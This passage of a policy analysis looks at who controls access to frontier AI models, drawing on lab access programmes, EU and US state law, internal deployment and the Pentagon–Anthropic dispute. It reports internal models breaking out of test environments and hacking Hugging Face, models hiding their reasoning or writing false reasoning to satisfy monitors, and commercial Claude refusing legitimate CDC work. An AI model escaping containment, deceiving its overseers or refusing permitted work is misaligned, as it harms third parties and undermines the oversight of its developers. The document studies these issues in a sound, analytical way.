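| Models | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited group, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Safeguards | A set specific to this tier, with stricter monitoring | A separate set, with less strict monitoring |
| Moving up | Needs a further review | Already the higher tier |

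OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for. Its guide doesn't list which requests each tier blocks, so a virologist can't use it to work out which tier a project needs. Both tiers cover only internal work, and an approved institution may not offer the model to outsiders through its own product.

Academic laboratories at US universities have a separate plan, which the head of the laboratory must apply for. Each laboratory needs its own approval, and the plan does not include the API. Laboratories in other countries need access through an institution with an Enterprise or Business agreement. OpenAI separately extends access to selected US and allied government partners working on public health and biodefence, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

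OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the April preview, required applicants to show that their research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit. They also needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. Only staff with an approved need could use the model, and the person applying had to show government ID. A small laboratory may have to set up safeguards that a large drug company already has.

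OpenAI runs another scheme for biologists who use its general-purpose models, and the contract terms are public. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an institution to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The institution must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. For example, if a thief uses a postdoctoral researcher's stolen password to cause harm with the model and the victim sues OpenAI, the university may have to pay, because the clause covers "any use" of the credentials that breaks the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt from it, which may help some state universities.

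These conditions are better evidence that an institution is well run than that each of its scientists is honest. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have helped develop biological weapons. The professional knowledge that makes a scientist more productive with a model could also make a malicious scientist more dangerous.

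Biologists also need to know which model answered them. If a classifier sends half of an experiment's questions to Opus 5, the results come from two models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any handover between models, and to repeat important analyses. Repetition matters even when the model stays the same. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 preprint that ran 480 analyses across six models. Some estimates led to different conclusions about the same question, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation.

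### Article 40: access without the company's consent

EU law lets researchers who study social media apply for data that companies have not made public. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and their research must concern risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health, or the company's measures against such risks.

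The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. If it approves them, it requires the company to provide the data. The company can ask for a change within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The company must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides on the request.

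For a closed AI model, the developer makes all of these decisions. It chooses the researchers, approves their purpose and judges whether its own trade secrets justify refusing access. It can also end their access, whereas under Article 40 the regulator decides this after hearing from the researcher. A public authority likewise licenses laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens, but OpenAI decides whether they may use GPT-Rosalind.

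Article 40 currently does little for researchers who want to test AI models. It gives them data rather than access to a model, and it applies to an AI company only if one of the company's services counts as a very large platform or search engine. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but university researchers cannot apply to start that process.

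A legal right also needs enforcement. The detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. A developer that gives access voluntarily may be quicker and more helpful than a platform that is legally required to, but researchers it turns down cannot appeal.

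### Protection for good-faith testing

Many people test public models without a special agreement with the company that makes them. To find out whether a model will give dangerous advice, they have to ask for it, which usually breaks the company's terms. The company may close their accounts, and in principle it could sue them for breach of contract or under laws against hacking.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body vet the researchers or hear their appeals. The technical protection probably matters more from day to day, because a company can stop research immediately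 by closing an account, without going to court.

US law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, though, and testing a model for biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, either for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety. The company may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise does not cover people who merely open an account and start testing, and signing the code is voluntary.

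Hurel and colleagues suggest protecting researchers from liability while requiring them to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. This seems a fair exchange, because the developer can fix the problem before others learn of it and the researcher has less reason to keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

### When the company can end the research

OpenAI's terms for biology research let the company suspend access at its sole discretion. For a biologist, this is a business risk like losing any other supplier, but for an evaluator it creates a conflict of interest, because the company may dislike the findings and also decides whether the evaluator can study its next model.

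This can have an effect even if companies don't threaten anyone. In the discussion of the June essay, some participants thought evaluators might reasonably keep special access secret, because publicity would lead other groups to ask for it too and make companies less willing to grant it. Others objected that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. A METR researcher wrote that METR usually raises access problems in its evaluation reports and keeps editorial control over those reports. The researcher also said that METR is not very adversarial with the companies from day to day and could ask for more than it does.

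No one in that discussion described a company cutting off an evaluator over an unwelcome result. This is only mildly reassuring, because an evaluator worried about future access might soften a report or avoid a sensitive test, and outsiders would not find out. Companies also choose whom to admit, and can pass over their harshest critics.

Good security practice can add to this dependence. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, so that forgotten accounts don't stay open. But evaluators then have to ask for access again, and the company may never have to explain why it didn't renew it. A contract could avoid this by fixing the period of access in advance, limiting early termination to security breaches or misuse, and letting an outside body settle disputes. Even without such a contract, evaluators can protect their readers by stating in each report which version they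 tested, how deep their access was, what the company refused and whether it could block publication.

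## Unreleased models: use inside the company that built them

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article, published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely, and the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones.

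OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers training and internal use as well as release. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

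Outsiders can see some of the gap between internal and public models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Outsiders can't easily check how hard the models are to control, because the sources are anonymous and describe internal tests.

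### Few users, light safeguards

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from development because the system is already doing useful work.

If misuse were the only danger, internal use would probably be the safest access class. A developer knows who its staff are, can check their backgrounds, and controls the computers they work on. It can read their usage logs without negotiating access with a customer. The weights stay on servers it controls, and it can switch the model off at any time.

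Internal models, however, often have lighter safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper report that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Employees can sometimes rewrite the model's standing instructions, so they could cause it to do harm, either deliberately or through carelessness.

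Much of this work goes into the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI generated about 90% of the company's code and that Claude plays an active role in designing its successor. OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fault in a model that writes training code could carry over into later models, while a fault in a public chatbot mainly affects its users. Reviewers might catch a fault in the training code, but they have more code to check as the model writes more.

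### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI used. OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models. It first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had tried to solve hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want. If so, vetting staff more carefully would not have prevented it. The formula in the opening section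 counts this kind of harm as a fixed sum, whatever the number of users.

Supervision also failed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The first signs came weeks before the break-in. A company can have complete records of what its models do and still not notice a problem in time.

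In November OpenAI set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools and has acknowledged that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

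Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false version that satisfies the people checking it. A company that depends on these records could overestimate how closely it is supervising a model.

### California and New York

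California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

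The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their main duties on internal use apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights and how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". The company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt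 from public-records laws.

The public learns much less about a model that stays inside the company. Developers must publish a transparency report on a new model only when they deploy it, and both laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment.

The two laws differ on several points, as the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* show:

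| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
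| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, for those who handle critical safety risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model used only by staff in California.

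Neither law defines "extensively". Twenty researchers trying out a model for a week would probably not count, and a whole company relying on it every day surely would, but most internal use starts as a small trial and grows into company-wide reliance. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March its abilities may be very different. But if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

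### An incident below the threshold

OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face itself, and California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
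- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No reported harm at Hugging Face came close to these thresholds. The last kind of event is the most likely to have applied because it requires no injury, but it would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI and shown materially greater catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have made the incident reportable either.

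On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that no other major AI developer had called for changes to the law.

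The proposal would close the gap that the break-in exposed, because it would no longer matter whether anyone had been hurt. But its narrow definition would leave out a model that damaged its own developer's systems or secretly spoiled the company's safety research. These may be the most likely failures when a model works mainly on its developer's code. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

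*Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. For internal use, California relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for it to check the summaries. A company that lies can face a penalty, but the state would first have to find out about the lie, most likely from an employee. Carnegie wants California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

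### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates products that companies place on the market or put into service, and its position on internal use is less clear. Article 2 contains two relevant exemptions. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

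Recital 97, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes. This exemption covers only processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A frontier developer therefore can't safely rely on the exemption.

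Suppose a company in Paris has its engineers use an unreleased frontier model to write code for its next product. Kwon and Casper argue that this use isn't exempt from the EU AI Act as scientific research, because its aim is commercial. It also isn't necessarily exempt as pre-market testing, because under Article 3(11) a company can put a system into service for its "own use". Under recital 97, a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. On this reading, the company has the same duties for its internal model as for a public one.

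There are good arguments against this reading. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and the company could argue that writing code for its next product is development. A recital can guide a court's interpretation of the act but doesn't create duties by itself. Article 3(11) also refers to own use in the Union, so this reading might not cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries in the act remain untested.

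The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the voluntary code of practice explains how signatories can meet them. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if the model never reaches the market. A serious cybersecurity breach can count as such an incident, so the code might cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, provided the act covers the model. But the company has to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the regulator may have little more than a general description of the company's safety procedures.

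### Power in a few companies

Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced AI systems would first run inside the companies developing them, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. One concern is that a company can use its best model to build a better one sooner, then use that model to speed up the next. If outsiders get only older models, the gap between their models and the company's may grow with each round, as in the forecast described in the section on research access.

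A few executives could then control abilities that nobody else has, such as finding flaws in almost any software. Governments and other companies would find it hard to prepare defences against an ability they didn't know existed. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company's private decisions about internal use also determine which public models arrive later, and when. A company that stops releasing models can still earn money by using them internally, perhaps to compete with its former customers.

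The opposing argument is that release spreads the risk. A public model reaches attackers as well as defenders, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. If a developer can't control a model in its own tests, releasing it to a million users gives it many more chances to do harm. Classifiers like those on Fable can block dangerous requests from users, but they were not designed to stop a model that breaks out while doing a harmless task.

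This is a good reason not to release such a model, but it doesn't show that the company should keep using it. A model that breaks out of test environments can harm outsiders before it is released, as happened to Hugging Face. The alternatives are to limit the model's permissions until better controls exist, to stop using it, or not to train it at all. OpenAI accepts part of this. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This would move the main decision from release to a much earlier stage.

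Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar by running Claude Security on Mythos 5. Such products spread the benefits widely and limit what attackers can use, but they do little about concentration of power, because the company keeps the full model and decides which products to offer, to whom and at what price.

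### One company in nearly every role

The developer can grant access because it owns the model. An employee needs a manager's permission, but the company doesn't have to apply to anyone. By contrast, a penetration-testing firm that wants Mythos must prove its credentials to Anthropic. Governments have rarely intervened in who uses a model inside a company. One exception is the US export order of June 2026, which barred even foreign employees from using a model.

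The company also decides what the unreleased model is used for. Its safety framework may rule out some uses, but the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The people watching how the model is used are mainly the company's own monitoring team, whose employer has an interest in continuing the work. Outsiders see little unless the company invites them in. METR, an outside evaluator, published its own report on the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the damage had occurred. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. AI regulators may not even know which internal models to ask about, though New York will at least learn which companies to ask through its registration scheme.

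Liability is simpler in one respect, because the developer and the user are the same company and can't blame each other. If an internal model breaks into someone else's network, the victim can identify whom to sue once it traces the attack, though it may need the developer's help to trace it. A court would still have to decide how existing law applies to a break-in that no employee ordered. The penalties under SB 53 are small for large developers, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

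A company can easily revoke access to a model, technically speaking, as long as the model remains on its servers. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the break-in, EconoTimes reports. A long pause would be expensive for a company whose models write most of its code, particularly if its rivals continued. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue for penalties, but it doesn't give the state power to order such a pause. The company using an internal model still decides whether to switch it off.

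## The Pentagon and Anthropic: the government as a customer

A government agency can buy access to an AI model as a company does, but it may run the model on classified networks, and it is part of the government that regulates the developer. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of all federal work.

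### A separate model with its own rules

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, only people who work in classified environments can use them. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reports that Anthropic modified the models to "refuse less" when handling classified material. An analyst studying a terrorist group, for example, may need help with documents that a public model would decline to discuss. Contractors such as the data-analysis company Palantir build Claude into the military's classified systems.

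Much of what outsiders know about how Claude Gov runs comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these differences, which neither side disputed:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
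| What Anthropic sees | Signs of harmful use | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Limits on use | General usage policy | Contract terms with fewer restrictions |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can adjust the safeguards | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |

The Pentagon's contract terms grew out of exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lets Anthropic relax its rules for a government customer if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The published example is foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives work against human trafficking and covert influence campaigns as illustrations. The bans on disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms went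 well beyond the published example and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

If an agency gets the commercial model instead, the model may refuse legitimate work. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the California court found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the fix.

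A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work, a check on the developer in addition to the kind of customer checks used in the cyber verification programmes. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for all lawful uses

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

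Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

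On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

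Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

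### What "supply chain risk" means

Congress gave the Pentagon this power after the Senate raised concerns in 2010 about attacks through the global technology industry. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

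Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also cited the company's contract demands and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for distrust.

In the lawsuit, Anthropic showed that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test it first. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim about sabotage during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future model.

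That is technically possible, since training shapes what a model will refuse and testers can miss a hidden flaw. But the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI or Google could do the same, so the case against Anthropic depended on whether the government trusted it. Other agencies seemed to trust it, since news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos Preview.

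The designation also covered less than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Customers could not have known this from Hegseth's post. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

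### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case included employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges.

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under Section 3252, the procurement law at issue in that case. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. The court disagreed, because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for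 two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it high security clearances.

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted the worry about future models that the California court had found insufficient.

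On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

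For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. Even the California court accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The remaining legal dispute is about how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. It does not address whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

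OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked to the press, though he was writing about a rival that had just won his company's business. If the layer can block a request, it does more than Claude Gov's monitor, which only records. The layer's value would depend on who controls its settings and whether anyone outside the Pentagon learns what it blocks.

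What a limit allows also depends on its wording. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* notes that OpenAI's general usage policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow lawful monitoring. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans has no exception for lawful surveillance.

### The two positions

The government's argument has four premises:

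1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military operates.
2. Laws and military policies already cover surveillance and autonomous weapons, a point the Pentagon made according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over military operations.
4. Soldiers cannot depend on a product whose maker may object in the middle of a crisis.

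It concludes that the contract should allow every lawful use.

Anthropic accepts the first premise, and Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The company's own argument runs as follows:

1. A developer knows how its model fails, and Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.
2. Congress wrote surveillance law before AI could analyse data about a whole population.
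3. No company has to sell its product for every lawful use, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

It concludes that a supplier may exclude such uses by contract.

Suppose a defence agency buys phone location records, shopping histories and advertising profiles that cover most American adults. It asks an AI model to link the records, work out where each person lives, worships and sees a doctor, and list everyone who attended a protest. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company, but it did not rule on data that agencies buy. The example assumes that every purchase and search is lawful.

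Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the agency can go ahead. Linking those records by hand would once have taken an enormous staff, and that obstacle protected people even where the law did not. The example therefore counts against the government's second premise and exposes a tension in the government's argument. If existing rules already prevented everything Anthropic wanted to ban, the ban would not restrict the Pentagon any further, so it matters only when the law permits the surveillance.

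The Pentagon could reply that it objects to a company interpreting the ban. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that account is right, Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see the arrangement as giving the company a veto.

Anthropic's position stops Claude from being used in the example, but it also has weaknesses. "Mass" is vague. Profiles of most American adults surely qualify, but profiles of 5,000 people who live near a military base may not. Company executives decide what qualifies, and voters cannot remove them. Another supplier might use the same freedom to refuse work on a war it opposes. The agency can also take its data to a competitor, so Anthropic's refusal protects Americans only if other capable developers refuse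 too. If they all did, a few companies would be setting national surveillance policy.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is stronger than its objection to surveillance. A manufacturer that considers its product unfit for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, whoever is in office. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mainly about a gap in the law, which Congress can close. Until Congress does, a company may reasonably decline to take part, but its refusal is a poor substitute for a statute that binds every agency and supplier.

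### Oversight and withdrawal on a classified network

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. If an analyst used Claude Gov to run the search in the example, the agency would breach its contract and Anthropic would probably never know. Asking how Claude is used can also antagonize the customer. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael's memo still cited the questioning as evidence of hostility.

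Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified work. They look mainly at whether an agency has obeyed the law and spent its money properly, and have less reason to check whether it kept a promise to a supplier. In the example, they might find that the programme was lawful and stop there. A contract could give an inspector general the monitor's risk scores and the job of reporting breaches to Anthropic, without Anthropic seeing any secret prompts.

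Liability is weak for similar reasons. People under secret surveillance may never find out, and US law bars most damages claims over wartime combat. A 1988 Supreme Court ruling also protects companies that build military equipment to government specifications, provided they warned of dangers they knew about. Courts may or may not extend this protection to AI models, but a developer has good reason to put its warnings in writing.

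Withdrawing access is harder still. Anthropic can cut off a Mythos partner within hours, but a Claude Gov model keeps working after delivery even if Anthropic wants to withdraw it. This makes it similar to an open-weight model, although only the government and its contractors can use it. Anthropic can withhold newer models, which hurts the customer more as the old one becomes outdated. It can also sue for breach of contract, but the government may ask the court to exclude secret evidence.

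The government can end the relationship whenever it likes, and it has ways to stop a supplier from leaving. Besides Hegseth's threat to compel supply, Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. The government also has regulatory powers, including the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. The Pentagon's main constraint was its own dependence on Claude. In early March its chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the removal was still under way on 11 September, after the deadline.

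## The June 2026 export order and GPT-5.6: the government deciding who gets access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, gave its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners instead of the public. Both restrictions had ended by mid-July. The administration has since set up a standing review of new models and refused to publish the review's rules.

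### A voluntary order

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gives federal agencies 60 days to prepare a review of the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

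The government would therefore get the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the 30 days come before the release to partners. If the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks in total.

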